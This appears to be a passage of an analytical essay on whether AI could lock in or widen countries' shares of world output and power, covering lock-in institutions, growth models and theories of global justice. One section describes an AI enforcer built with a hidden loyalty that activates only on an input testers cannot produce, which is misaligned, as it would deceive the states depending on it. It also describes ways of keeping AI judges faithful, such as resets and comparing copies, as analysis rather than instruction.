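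The institution would need a record of what the founders wanted. A written treaty is a poor record because its authors cannot foresee every case. Negotiators in 1950 might have defined industrial power by steel production, and their text would be no help with computer chips. An AI system could spend years learning from the founders what they meant, and the institution could store it and consult it whenever a new case arose. Digital error correction would keep the copies exact, and keeping them in many places would ensure that some survived any local disaster.

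The harder task is to keep the systems that do the daily work faithful. People change their values as they age, learn and face social pressure, and AI systems that keep learning might change theirs too. The institution could therefore reset its systems often, or start a fresh copy of the original judge for every important decision. It could give several copies the same facts in different orders and check whether they reach the same verdict. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If an argument kept causing the judges to disagree, a cautious institution could refuse to consider it or, in the extreme case, stop philosophical and technological progress altogether.

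Finally, loyal AI systems could do all the essential work, so the institution would not depend on soldiers who can refuse orders or officials who can join a coup, and there would be no succession to fight over. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that even one AI guard for every person would be affordable. In 2022, renting computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, and they expect the price to fall a lot. They think much lighter surveillance, aimed at weapons of mass destruction, rival armies and unauthorised departures into space, would probably be enough.

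They are confident that values can be stored and that an already dominant institution can be defended, but less confident that AI systems can be built to stay faithful. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any drift it didn't want. Their claim is about what is feasible, and they only briefly discuss whether anyone would want to do it. Other writers have been cautious too. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his series of essays on AI and the future, and describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

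### Whether states would agree and comply

Rival states often fail to make bargains that would benefit them all, because none can trust the others to keep their word. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that states could solve this problem by jointly designing an AI to enforce their agreements, much like Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, and arming it. But each state would have to believe that the others' engineers had not secretly made the AI loyal to their own side. Testing may not rule this out, since a system could be built to misbehave only when it receives an input the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Tools for examining a system's internal workings might detect the hidden loyalty, though Finnveden and colleagues are unsure how good such tools will become.

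A treaty to preserve shares of power would need an enforcer stronger than either the United States or China to hold them to their shares. The leading states would first have to hand over the military superiority that the treaty was supposed to preserve for them, and they have the most to lose by doing so. They might prefer to enforce the treaty themselves, but then it would bind weaker states while constraining the leading ones only as long as they chose to comply. Small states might have little say either way, because the condition in *AGI and Lock-in* is support from states with a large majority of the world's power, and a minority of governments could hold that much.

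Fixed percentages are harder to enforce than a ban on a weapon. Some economies will always grow faster than others, so the enforcer would have to keep taxing the fast ones or holding them back. In discussing taxes on capital, Trammell argues that investors would move their capital to whichever country refused to take part. When capital grows quickly, that country might soon outgrow all the others combined and be able to threaten anyone who tried to punish it. Some capital might also move to international waters or into space, where no state has jurisdiction. Trammell sees only tenuous hope in AI that could detect cheating quickly and commit governments to punishing it. An enforcer that was already dominant could stop capital from escaping, so the treaty would be in danger mainly in the years before the enforcer became dominant.

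A country's next government, or its next generation of voters, may also want to leave the treaty. States also break up. A treaty made in 1950 would have given the Soviet Union 9.6% of world output, and four decades later that share would have had to be divided among 15 countries. The stored judges could decide how to divide it, but any rule they chose would create losers who had never agreed to it. The founders could allow some way to make changes, such as a vote, and make everything else permanent.

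States could still reach lock-in gradually despite these obstacles. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution does not have to be permanent from the start. States might first build one that they expected to last a few decades, perhaps to control weapons, and then extend its life as the technology improved and their confidence grew. There might never be a single moment when governments decided to make the ranking permanent, or when a poor country could refuse.

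## Whether AI would hold national shares steady or widen the gaps

Under full automation, national shares would stay constant without any treaty if every country had the same technology and saved the same fraction of its income. But countries have rarely had the same technology. Large economies can afford more research than small ones, and poor countries have usually got new machines later and used them less. Fast growth makes both differences matter more. A country ten years behind an economy growing at 2% a year is about a fifth poorer than that economy. With 18% growth, the same lag would leave it more than 80% poorer.

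### When larger economies grow faster

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the leading AI country could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. He calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do mental and physical work. A country could then turn its output into more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output and better technology. The formula for full automation, *Y* = *A* × *K*, gives steady growth only because it holds technology, *A*, fixed. If a larger economy pays for more research, its technology improves faster and its lead over smaller economies widens.

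Davidson represents this with a hyperbolic equation, *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*). *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is the number of years since the start, and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The economy grows at the rate *k* × *Y*, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Ratio | Smaller country's share |
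|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 25% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 14% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 2% |

The larger country starts by growing at 2% a year and the smaller one at 1%. By year 49 the larger is growing at 100% a year and the smaller at only 2%. The smaller country has nearly doubled its output, but its share has fallen from a third to a fiftieth. In year 50 the equation gives the larger country infinite output, which is impossible, so the model is useful only up to the point where land, energy or the limits of technology slow growth. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for the leader to end up with nearly everything. He thinks very advanced technology might allow doublings within weeks.

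### Trade and the 50% threshold

The example has no trade, and Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that real countries trade a great deal. With trade, the size of the trading bloc is the deciding factor. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to pull away alone, the countries producing the other three-quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country can therefore outgrow the world only if it starts with more than half of world output, or has allies who bring the total above half.

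Davidson thinks AI could lift the United States over this threshold. He writes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (This assumes an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since the American share can't rise eightfold from 25%.) Maddison's figures suggest a smaller rise for Britain, from 5.2% in 1820 to 9.0% in 1870, though its industrialisation had begun decades before 1820. A rise in the ratio on that scale would leave the United States below 40%.

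Davidson adds that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, but this depends on the measure. The United States and the European Union together produce about 44% at market prices, and a few more allies bring the total above half. At purchasing power parity (PPP), the two produce only 29%. PPP may be the better measure here, since a bloc that stopped trading with outsiders would depend on what it could make at home.

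No country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes many steps in many countries, and an isolated United States would have to work out for itself how to build the chip-printing machines that the Dutch company ASML makes. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, so a country with more than half of the total still has more than half. He thinks a leading country would be more likely to withdraw from trade gradually, or to use the threat of withdrawal to win terms that let it pull ahead. If output were doubling every year or faster, the leading country would soon recover the output it lost.

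The example assumes that the break hurts every country equally. If a leader with 60% of world output lost three-quarters of its production and the other countries lost half of theirs, the leader's share would fall to 43% and it would no longer be on course to outgrow them.

### Whether a leader could keep its technology to itself

Davidson finds fairly convincing the objection that the leader has to discover new technology, while everyone else can copy it. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in early 2025, by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing power to think with, and Davidson believes the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign developers can also train models on the answers of any model that a company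 sells access to. Spies and hackers are hard to stop, and a buyer can take a robot or a chip apart.

Trade would spread the technology too. AI supplies cheap mental work, which is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of these are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots. The German firm could keep most of the gain if several American companies competed to sell this service, though a single American monopoly could take most of it. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the country has a big lead in AI. He leaves open whether American companies could later buy up the factories, or tell their AI systems not to help foreign firms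 copy anything.

To prevent all this, a government would have to forbid its own companies many profitable sales, accepting a lower national income in return for a larger share of the world's income. Davidson doubts that the United States would normally do this, because its companies compete and many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies. He can imagine it happening if a small group seized power and ran the government with obedient AI, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. A bloc led by China could do the same. He concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He does not know whether any country will make that effort.

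A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where the essay also appeared as *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects secrecy to become much easier once AI systems do the research, because few people will know anything worth leaking and human spies will have no way to get access. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it. This is a good reason to worry less about espionage, but a rival could still learn from any product the small nation sold abroad.

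The American research organisation RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that has become self-reinforcing. A country with better AI uses more of it, reinvests the proceeds and gets further ahead, until its rivals cannot catch up through policy or competition alone.

A bloc might also hesitate for fear of setting a precedent. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of output. By Davidson's reasoning, 51 of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody. Davidson thinks the fear would not stop a single country, whose government can prevent its regions from breaking away, or a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy. His point about ideology seems weaker for small allies, because large members could exclude dictatorships out of a shared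 belief in democracy and still stop sharing technology with small democracies.

### Making a lead permanent in space

A technological lead might not last even if nobody could copy the leader's technology. If technology has an ultimate limit, the leader will eventually reach it and stop improving, and the other countries will catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could prevent this by seizing the solar system's unclaimed energy while still ahead, a possibility that *How to make the future better* also raises.

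If a country with 90% of world output seized 90% of the solar system's resources, its share would stay the same, but it would no longer need better technology to keep it. It is harder to say whether a country with 60% of output could take more than 90%. Arriving first would have to bring a large advantage, and other countries would have strong reason to resist unless the leader could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty. Davidson thinks a winner-takes-all race is plausible but leaves the question open.

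He also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. If it had $1 trillion of machines and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital he attributes to everyone else. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because governments would probably intervene. He originally estimated that soon after AGI, machines would take about a year to double, but later decided that much faster growth was more plausible than he had thought. If one company did outgrow the world, its home country would host an enormous share of world output, but would have little of the power that usually goes with it unless its government could control the company.

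### When poor countries automate later

Gaps can also widen when nobody tries to hold technology back. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI* (2026), by the grantmaker Rafael Latham-Proença, gives the example of Mali, where the average income was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. The inventions of the industrial revolution did reach Mali, but so slowly that the gap widened. Latham-Proença expects something similar during what he calls the detachment window, the years when AI is speeding up growth in the richest economies and the others have not yet caught up with the change.

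His model treats the economy as a long list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. If machines do a fraction *f* of them, output is

*Y* = (*K*/*f*)^*f* × (*AL*/(1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*),

where *K* is capital, *L* is the number of workers and *A* is their productivity. If machines do 40% of the tasks, the country spreads its capital over that 40% and its workers over the other 60%. The tasks complement one another, so doing a great deal of one cannot make up for leaving another undone. As *f* approaches 1, the shortage of workers that limits the value of extra machines disappears, and growth can become much faster.

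Employers automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. Latham-Proença gives four reasons why this would happen later in poor countries:

- AI will probably automate mental work first, and poor countries have more of their output in farming, mining and other physical work.
- Robots are expensive, and poor countries pay higher interest on what they borrow to buy them.
- Low wages leave less to save. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves $15,000 if it replaces a $65,000 worker in Seattle, but loses $48,000 if it replaces a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe, Malawi's capital.
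- Machines need reliable electricity, internet connections and managers who know how to reorganise a firm around them.

The wage example exaggerates the difference, as Latham-Proença (2026) acknowledges in the technical note *Catch-up growth after AI*. Low-paid workers often get less done, perhaps because they lack good equipment, so the cost per completed task differs less than wages do.

If the cost of machines keeps falling at a steady rate, a cost disadvantage becomes a delay in automation. Suppose machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years. The poor country needs a little over three halvings to reach the same point, so it automates about ten years later. This model leaves out the difference between mental and physical work, which would complicate the estimate.

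### What a ten-year lag does

In Latham-Proença's central scenario, the richest economies take 15 years to automate fully, and their growth rises from 2% to 18% a year. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later. Latham-Proença compares this with a future in which AI speeds up growth in the Global South immediately. The Global South here means the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China. By year 25, their average income with the lag is about a fifth of what it would have been without it.

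Once both paths have received the full boost to growth, the final income ratio is *e*^(*BD*), where *B* is the boost and *D* is the lag in years. A boost of 16 percentage points and a lag of ten years give a ratio of *e*^1.6, or 4.95. The table applies the formula to other lags and, using lower growth rates from the technical note, to less complete automation.

| Human tasks that machines take over | Final growth rate | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
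|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 24.5 |
| 75% | 12.1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

These ratios compare the Global South with itself. A comparison with the richest economies must also include ordinary growth, which the model sets at 2.5% a year in the Global South and 2% in those economies. Including it makes only a small difference. The income gap between the two groups would grow about 4.4 times in 25 years, almost as much as the gap between Mali and Britain grew in two centuries.

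People in the Global South would still become much richer. Under the central settings, their average income would rise from $4,200 to about $22,000 over the 25 years, compared with about $108,000 if there were no lag.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the 18% growth rate, which Latham-Proença took from a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their scenario, a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, and people eventually invest 56% of output. Lower investment, or a shortage of land or minerals, would slow growth. The 15-year takeoff is a compromise between the fast pace of AI research and the decades factories took to adopt electric motors. The model also assumes robots can do most physical work, and it leaves out trade, migration and capital flows between countries. Latham-Proença calls the central number "too fragile for a literal bet".

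The outcome after year 25 is even less certain. The gap could stay as it is, close as the boost fades, or keep widening if growth continues to accelerate. It could also close while growth remained high, but Latham-Proença thinks this would require growth to depend mainly on ideas that poor countries can copy for free, rather than on machines they have to buy.

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thinks the model is too optimistic about poor countries because it assumes that they eventually automate as fully as rich ones. Many places still do not make full use of electricity and computers, generations after these technologies arrived. The few countries that did catch up used low wages to win export markets and reinvested their earnings, and AI could close this route by automating the low-wage work. Latham-Proença agrees that the assumption is probably too optimistic. If the Global South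 ended up growing at 12.1% while the frontier grew at 18%, the income gap between them would double about every 12 years instead of settling at a stable ratio.

### How quickly earlier technologies spread

The ten-year lag comes mainly from *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), in which Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. For each technology, they plotted how use grew in each country. The curves for telephones, for example, have much the same shape everywhere, but some start later and some run lower. A later start means the telephone arrived later, and a lower curve means the country used it less after it arrived.

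Technologies reached countries an average of 42 years after they were invented. The delay has shrunk over time, most of all in poor countries. For the internet, personal computers and mobile phones, slow adopters were only six to eight years behind fast ones. But the gap in how much countries use a technology has widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western countries, among which Comin and Mestieri include Japan. They calculate that differences in the spread of technology would have multiplied the income gap between the two groups by 2.9 between 1820 and 2000. The gap actually grew by a factor of 3.9. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

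Latham-Proença therefore adds a few years to the six-to-eight-year delay to account for lower use. The adjustment is rough because a country that never uses a technology fully stays behind rather than catching up a few years later.

A newer study gives some reason to expect better. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies for the World Intellectual Property Organization. They found that developing economies still use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, but that the gap has vanished for recent mobile networks, with 4G used at 135% of the advanced level. The same researchers call this leapfrogging in *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?* (2026) and cite M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by text message.

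The mobile figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they count everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. In the same study, developing economies reach only 44% of the level in advanced economies for the internet, 24% for cars and 22% for harvesters. Chatbots on phones may spread the way mobile coverage did, but robots that do farm work need money, fuel and repairs, so harvesters are probably a better guide to how those robots will spread.

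### Access without productivity

Early figures show that AI use is also widespread but uneven. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), in *The Next Great Divergence*, counts 1.2 billion AI users after three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But only about 5% of people use AI in many low-income countries, compared with two in three in some rich economies. In an article on the report, UNDP adds that fewer than one in five rural people in Asia and the Pacific can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet.

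UNDP expects AI to widen the gaps between countries unless governments act. Its *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) contrasts this with half a century in which many poorer countries gradually gained on richer ones, though other studies find that poorer countries began catching up on average only around 2000. UNDP's argument rests mostly on how unprepared poor countries are, which is better evidence of who will benefit first than of how far the gap will grow. It also estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific.

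In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an IMF working paper, Imam and Temple (2026) explain that access to AI may not be enough because countries differ in their ability to turn cheap AI into higher productivity, which they call a conversion gap. They sorted countries into four groups by total factor productivity (the part of output that the amount of capital and labour does not explain) relative to the United States, and counted how often countries changed group between 1960 and 2015. A country in the lowest group had an 11.4% chance of leaving it within five years, which implies an average stay of 44 years. The equivalent stay was 16 years for capital and 32 for human capital (measured mainly by schooling), so countries have found it easier to acquire machines and education than to use them well.

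Countries with less human capital also took longer to leave the lowest productivity group. The average stay was 79 years for countries below the median level of human capital and 28 years for those above it. Imam and Temple do not claim that schooling caused the difference, since better-educated countries also tend to have better managers, banks and governments. They found no sign that the spread of computers and the internet had helped the least productive countries move up. The average stay was 38 years before 1995 and 56 years afterwards, although chance could explain the increase.

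Imam and Temple then tried two assumptions about AI. If AI helped countries at every level move up, the average stay in the lowest group would fall from 44 years to 29. If it mainly helped countries that already had strong human capital, the stay would rise to 59 years. Imam and Temple chose these effects for illustration, so the results don't show which is more likely. The results do show that the poorest countries could become less likely to catch up even if AI were in use everywhere.

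### Equal wages and unequal ownership

A standard theory of trade suggests that AI could narrow the wage gap between rich and poor countries. In the Heckscher–Ohlin model, countries differ in how much of each kind of labour and capital they have, and free trade pushes the wage for a given kind of worker towards the same level everywhere. Rich countries earn more per person because more of their people are skilled. If AI replaced office workers before builders and farm workers, wages for skilled work would fall, and rich countries would lose much of their wage advantage.

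The outcome then depends on who owns the AI. Suppose the North has 20 people, 60% of them skilled, and the South has 80, 15% of them skilled. Skilled workers earn $40,000 and unskilled workers $10,000, so average income is $28,000 in the North and $14,500 in the South. AI then brings everyone's wage to $15,000 and earns its owners as much as all the workers earn together. If the North owns 80% of the AI, its average income becomes $75,000 and the South's $18,750. Wages are now equal, but the North's average income has gone from about twice the South's to four times. The South would have to own about 55% of the AI to keep its original share of world income.

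This example is artificial, and the theory leaves out a lot. Identical workers earn very different wages in different countries today. If AI made skilled workers more productive instead of replacing them, even wages might diverge. If robots could soon do physical work, the South's workers would lose their advantage. Competition between AI companies could also drive prices down until most of the gain went to their customers. But as the example suggests, owning machines matters more for national shares than earning high wages, because a country whose people earn good wages and own no machines would have a small and shrinking part of an automated economy.

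### If AI adds little to growth

Many economists think AI's effect on growth will be too small for any of this to matter much. According to Latham-Proença, most mainstream forecasts put it between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year. With a ten-year lag, his formula would give a final gap of between 1% and 16%, not a factor of five. IMF researchers who assumed high adoption in sub-Saharan Africa expected AI to add a total of about 4% to the region's output over ten years. Even in a scenario of rapid AI progress, AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected growth of only about 5% a year in 2050. If AI accounted for three percentage points of that, a ten-year lag would cost the Global South about a quarter of its income.

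Latham-Proença replies that people who expected AI to become powerful have made better predictions over the past five years. That is fair about what AI can do, but an economy with excellent software can still wait years for power stations, permits and robots. He accepts that his main point matters much less if machines cannot do physical work, because poor countries could then specialise in that work.

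If the modest forecasts are right, national shares will keep changing for ordinary reasons, and India's will probably keep rising. Shares would hold steady only if the benefits of AI reached every country at about the same time and in proportion to its size, and the evidence on earlier technologies makes this unlikely. If AI greatly speeds up growth, the gap between the frontier and most poor countries will probably widen. How far it widens depends mostly on how fast the frontier grows and how much poor countries manage to use the technology.

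### A freeze as a floor

If gaps widen by default, a freeze would keep a poor country from falling as well as from rising. Latham-Proença's central scenario gives a rough idea of how much that protection could be worth. The Global South, as he defines it, now produces about 18% of world output at market prices. The table assumes that everyone else grows at the frontier rate, that populations grow equally fast, and that the freeze works through payments that do not reduce total output.

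| After 25 years | Global South's share of world income | Average income there |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year lag, no freeze | 5% | $22,000 |
| Ten-year lag, with a freeze | 18% | $82,000 |
| No lag, no freeze | 20% | $108,000 |

With the lag, the freeze would make people in the Global South almost four times as rich as they would otherwise be. Without the lag, it would cost them about a tenth of their income, because their share would otherwise have risen slightly. The loss could be much greater for a country about to begin a long rise, as China was in 1950.

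The benefit also depends on how states carry out the freeze. In the table, the rest of the world pays the Global South about 13% of world income every year. States could instead keep shares constant by slowing the frontier to the Global South's pace, which would hurt the leaders' pride less but might be no less costly to them. This would preserve poor countries' relative weight, which might matter a great deal in a war or a negotiation, but average income in the Global South would be $22,000, the same as with no freeze. Payments would protect poor countries' share of consumption but not their share of control.

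A poor country would do best with a guarantee that its share could not fall but could still rise. Shares add up to 100%, so if every country were guaranteed at least its present share, none could gain. Poor countries could have such a guarantee only if rich countries accepted that their own shares could fall.

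## Whether it is wrong to hold states in their present places

A promise that every country will keep its present share of world power can sound fair, since no country would lose ground. The case against it rests on four premises:

1. Relative power between peoples matters, over and above how well their members live.
2. Making a ranking permanent needs a stronger justification than living with it for a time.
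3. No such justification exists for today's ranking.
4. Share-preserving AI would make today's ranking permanent.

If all four claims are true, no one can justify building share-preserving AI or signing a treaty that relies on it. The claim about relative power has the best-developed arguments against it, because philosophers have debated for half a century whether inequality between peoples (the members of political communities, usually states) matters in itself.

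### Everyone a hundred times richer

Suppose every country's real output rises a hundredfold, so the ratios between countries stay the same. Malawi now produces roughly $600 per person a year at market prices. That becomes $60,000, about Germany's level today, and Malawi can afford good hospitals, schools and roads. American output per person rises from about $95,000 to $9.5 million.

Malawi would still lack some things that a country can get only by outmatching or outbidding others. Security depends partly on outmatching others. If a hostile state also had a hundred times as much to spend on weapons, Malawi's larger defence budget might make it no safer. But some means of defence have a roughly fixed price, and an economy of $1.3 trillion could pay for air defences that one of $13 billion could not afford, though the benefit would last only until a richer attacker made them obsolete.

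Malawi would also gain some bargaining power, since a well-fed country can refuse a bad offer. But Malawi would need access to a great power's market far more than the great power would need access to Malawi's, so only the great power could gain leverage by threatening to end trade.

If governments weighted votes on space rules by economic output, or auctioned asteroids and orbits, Malawi's share would still be about 0.01%. It might get no asteroids if whoever arrived first could keep them.

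Relative power matters, but often less than absolute wealth. If world output only doubled, and Malawi's share of it also doubled, its output per person would be $2,400 instead of $60,000. Few Malawians would choose the larger share. The premise still holds, because it requires only that relative power matter to some degree.

### Domination and sovereign equality

The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of the republican theory of freedom, which gives a reason to care about power even when nobody uses it. On this theory, a person is free only if nobody else can interfere with them at will. A slave with a kind master may never receive an unwelcome order, but still has to stay in the master's favor. Pettit and other republicans call this relation domination.

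A much richer Malawi could be in a similar position if its hospitals and ministries ran on AI from one foreign supplier. Even if the supplier never threatened to cut off the service, Malawi's diplomats might still consider that possibility before every vote at the United Nations. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) is willing to assume that the domination of a group matters because of its effect on the individuals in it. Here, the effect on Malawians would be that their elected government could not safely do what they had elected it to do.

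In *What is a Free State?*, Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni apply the theory to states. They argue that globalisation has created new ways to dominate a state, and that companies and other non-state actors can do this, not only governments. An AI company with no competitors would be an obvious candidate.

Domination depends on both how much power a state has and whether anyone can check it. A great power that must obey an independent court may not dominate its small neighbour, and two equally strong states with no law between them can terrorise each other. The republican theory therefore does not require equal shares of power. In *A normative foundation for statism*, Smith even uses freedom from domination to defend the view that people owe distributive equality only to their fellow citizens. But neither the United States nor China has much reason to accept a check strong enough to bind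 it, and freezing shares of power without such a check would leave weaker states open to domination for as long as the freeze lasted.

International law's principle of sovereign equality, which the UN Charter adopts, gives every state the same basic legal rights and allows none to command another. This equality is formal and has always coexisted with huge differences in power, so fixed shares would not violate it. A treaty that nobody could ever revise is harder to reconcile with it. Future Malawian governments would have to obey terms they had not negotiated and could not renounce, even if every Malawian wanted to.

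### Rawls and the duty of assistance

The philosopher John Rawls gives a strong argument against caring about relative wealth between peoples. Within a country, he is an egalitarian. His difference principle, set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), permits inequalities of wealth and income only if they benefit the worst-off, but he refused to apply it between countries.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013, revised June 2026) lists the eight principles of Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999), including duties to respect other peoples' independence, keep treaties and honour human rights. The last principle requires peoples to help societies that cannot govern themselves decently because of poverty or weak institutions. This duty of assistance ends once a society can run its own affairs, even if, in words the Mises Review quotes from Rawls, the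 society "may still be relatively poor".

Rawls imagines representatives who choose rules for the world without knowing how large or rich their own peoples are. He thinks they would want enough wealth to maintain just institutions and would not need more. He also thinks a country's prosperity depends mainly on its political culture and institutions.

Rawls's most persuasive example has two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Decades later, the industrial country is richer. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax it to support the pastoral one. Drew explains in lecture slides on Rawls that an egalitarian rule with no cut-off would continue the tax for as long as the gap remained.

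A Malawi with $60,000 per person would probably be well past the cut-off, so other peoples would owe it nothing more. But this does not mean Rawls's view supports the freeze. If the pastoral country later decided to build factories, a freeze would keep its share the same, so its choices would no longer determine its place. Rawls also accepts that inequality is unjust if it prevents peoples from treating one another as equals, for instance when they negotiate treaties, though he expects this to be rare among well-governed peoples. And political culture would explain less of a country's wealth under full automation, because much would depend on how much capital the country started with.

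### Nagel on justice outside the state

Thomas Nagel, in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), goes further and argues that there is no justice outside the state. A state forces its laws on its citizens in their name, so each citizen can demand a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. Nagel, as quoted in the Mises Review, calls citizens "fellow participants in a collective enterprise of coercively imposed legal and political institutions". In his view, Americans and Malawians share no such enterprise, so while they have humanitarian duties to each other, such as helping the starving and refraining from murder, Americans do not have to justify being richer.

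This fits how most people think about citizenship. Canadians feel the effects of American policy every day without expecting a vote in American elections. Trade alone does not seem to create the missing relation either. Brian Barry, another philosopher in the debate, observed that prehistoric people traded pottery and weapons over long distances, and we would hardly say that the traders formed a single cooperative enterprise.

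Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel reply in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (roughly, "No justice outside the state?"). They point to the World Trade Organization, whose rules a country must accept as a package or lose access to world markets. A poor country cannot realistically refuse, so they think the organisation makes rules for that country's citizens much as a government does. Arash Abizadeh adds that states coerce foreigners simply by guarding their borders.

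An AI enforcer able to hold back any economy would be far more coercive than the World Trade Organization. If it claimed to act for all peoples, it would come close to meeting Nagel's condition for demands of justice to apply. If two great powers imposed it without claiming to act for anyone else, Nagel's theory would seem to give other peoples no grounds to complain of injustice, although they would have had no say. Course notes from Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) raise a similar worry about citizens, that Nagel's argument might make the case for equality weaker in a dictatorship than in a democracy, which would be perverse.

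Some philosophers hold a more moderate view, that everyone has a claim to enough but nobody has a claim to as much as others have. Tasioulas, in *Global justice without end?*, agrees with Rawls that the duty to help should have a cut-off but considers Rawls's too low. This view is convincing for food and medicine but less so for power, because how much power is enough depends on how much others have. An army large enough to deter a neighbour stops being large enough when the neighbour's army grows. Someone who thinks peoples need only enough independence could therefore still oppose a freeze that left Malawi with too little.

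### The replies of Beitz and Pogge

Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that Rawls's own reasoning should lead him to apply the difference principle to the whole world. Beitz's reasons were that nobody chooses the country they are born in, and that the world economy is already a scheme of cooperation whose rules affect how much everyone gets.

Beitz also rejects the comparison between a pastoral people and a person who chooses leisure. A person bears the consequences of their own choice, but grandchildren in the pastoral country are poorer because of a choice other people made. A freeze would extend those consequences to every later generation.

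He has other reasons for concern that do not assume equality is good in itself. A large gap can humiliate people in the poorer country, weaken their control over their own affairs and make political decisions between countries unfair. All three could persist in the hundredfold world, where nobody is hungry.

In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge (1994) argues against Rawls on Rawls's own terms. He grants, for the sake of argument, that humanity divides neatly into peoples who acquired their territories innocently, then asks why borders should matter so much to people's prospects. It makes little difference whether someone is born in Kansas or Iowa, but a great deal whether they are born Mexican or American.

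Rawls blames much of the misery in poor countries on oppressive governments and corrupt elites. Pogge agrees that these are common but adds that richer outsiders do much of the corrupting, for example by bribing politicians to accept hazardous waste or by helping a favoured faction take power. He thinks nobody can eradicate this while income gaps remain enormous. This is his most useful point for the hundredfold case, because if everyone became a hundred times richer, a Malawian minister would earn a hundred times more, but a foreign company could also offer a bribe a hundred times larger. So even a people that cared only about having just institutions at home would have a reason to want smaller gaps.

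Pogge proposed taxing pollution and the extraction of natural resources, with the proceeds going to the global poor. Each people would keep full control of its resources, but humanity would hold a kind of minority stake in them. He suggested raising up to 1% of world output, then about $270 billion and now about $1.3 trillion. He thought such a small tax might be enough because today's gaps between countries come more from centuries of compounding than from any strong tendency of markets to widen them.

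AI could create that strong tendency. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, keeping the Global South's share of income steady would take about 13% of world income a year. Pogge's tax would also do little for relative power, since recipients would get income but no control over the resources.

In two later essays, Pogge questions the framework. Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, objects that Rawls's domestic theory counts only the interests of individuals, while his international theory gives them no weight. Pogge (2004), in *"Assisting" the Global Poor*, considers it a serious error to discuss global poverty mainly as a question of aid. He argues that if rich countries help to write the rules that keep others poor, they should first stop doing harm, and that a duty to do no harm has no cut-off point.

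### People whose labour nobody needs

*The Invisibility Hypothesis*, a paper on AGI and the Global South, suggests that as machines take over scientific discovery, economic coordination and government, a person's relevance may depend less on skill or intelligence and more on infrastructure, geopolitics and whether institutions include them. This danger has little to do with income ratios. In the paper's best case, AGI brings knowledge and essential services to everyone, and location no longer matters. In the worst, people who are already marginal become "functionally irrelevant to global systems". The paper presents both as possibilities, based on early signs from current uses of AI.

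Poor countries would lose a form of power they have now if other countries no longer needed their workers. Clothing companies need Bangladeshi factory workers, and British hospitals need nurses from abroad. If machines could replace both, a strike or a ban on emigration would no longer be a threat. Owning the machines would protect a country from this loss, but most poor countries own few of them.

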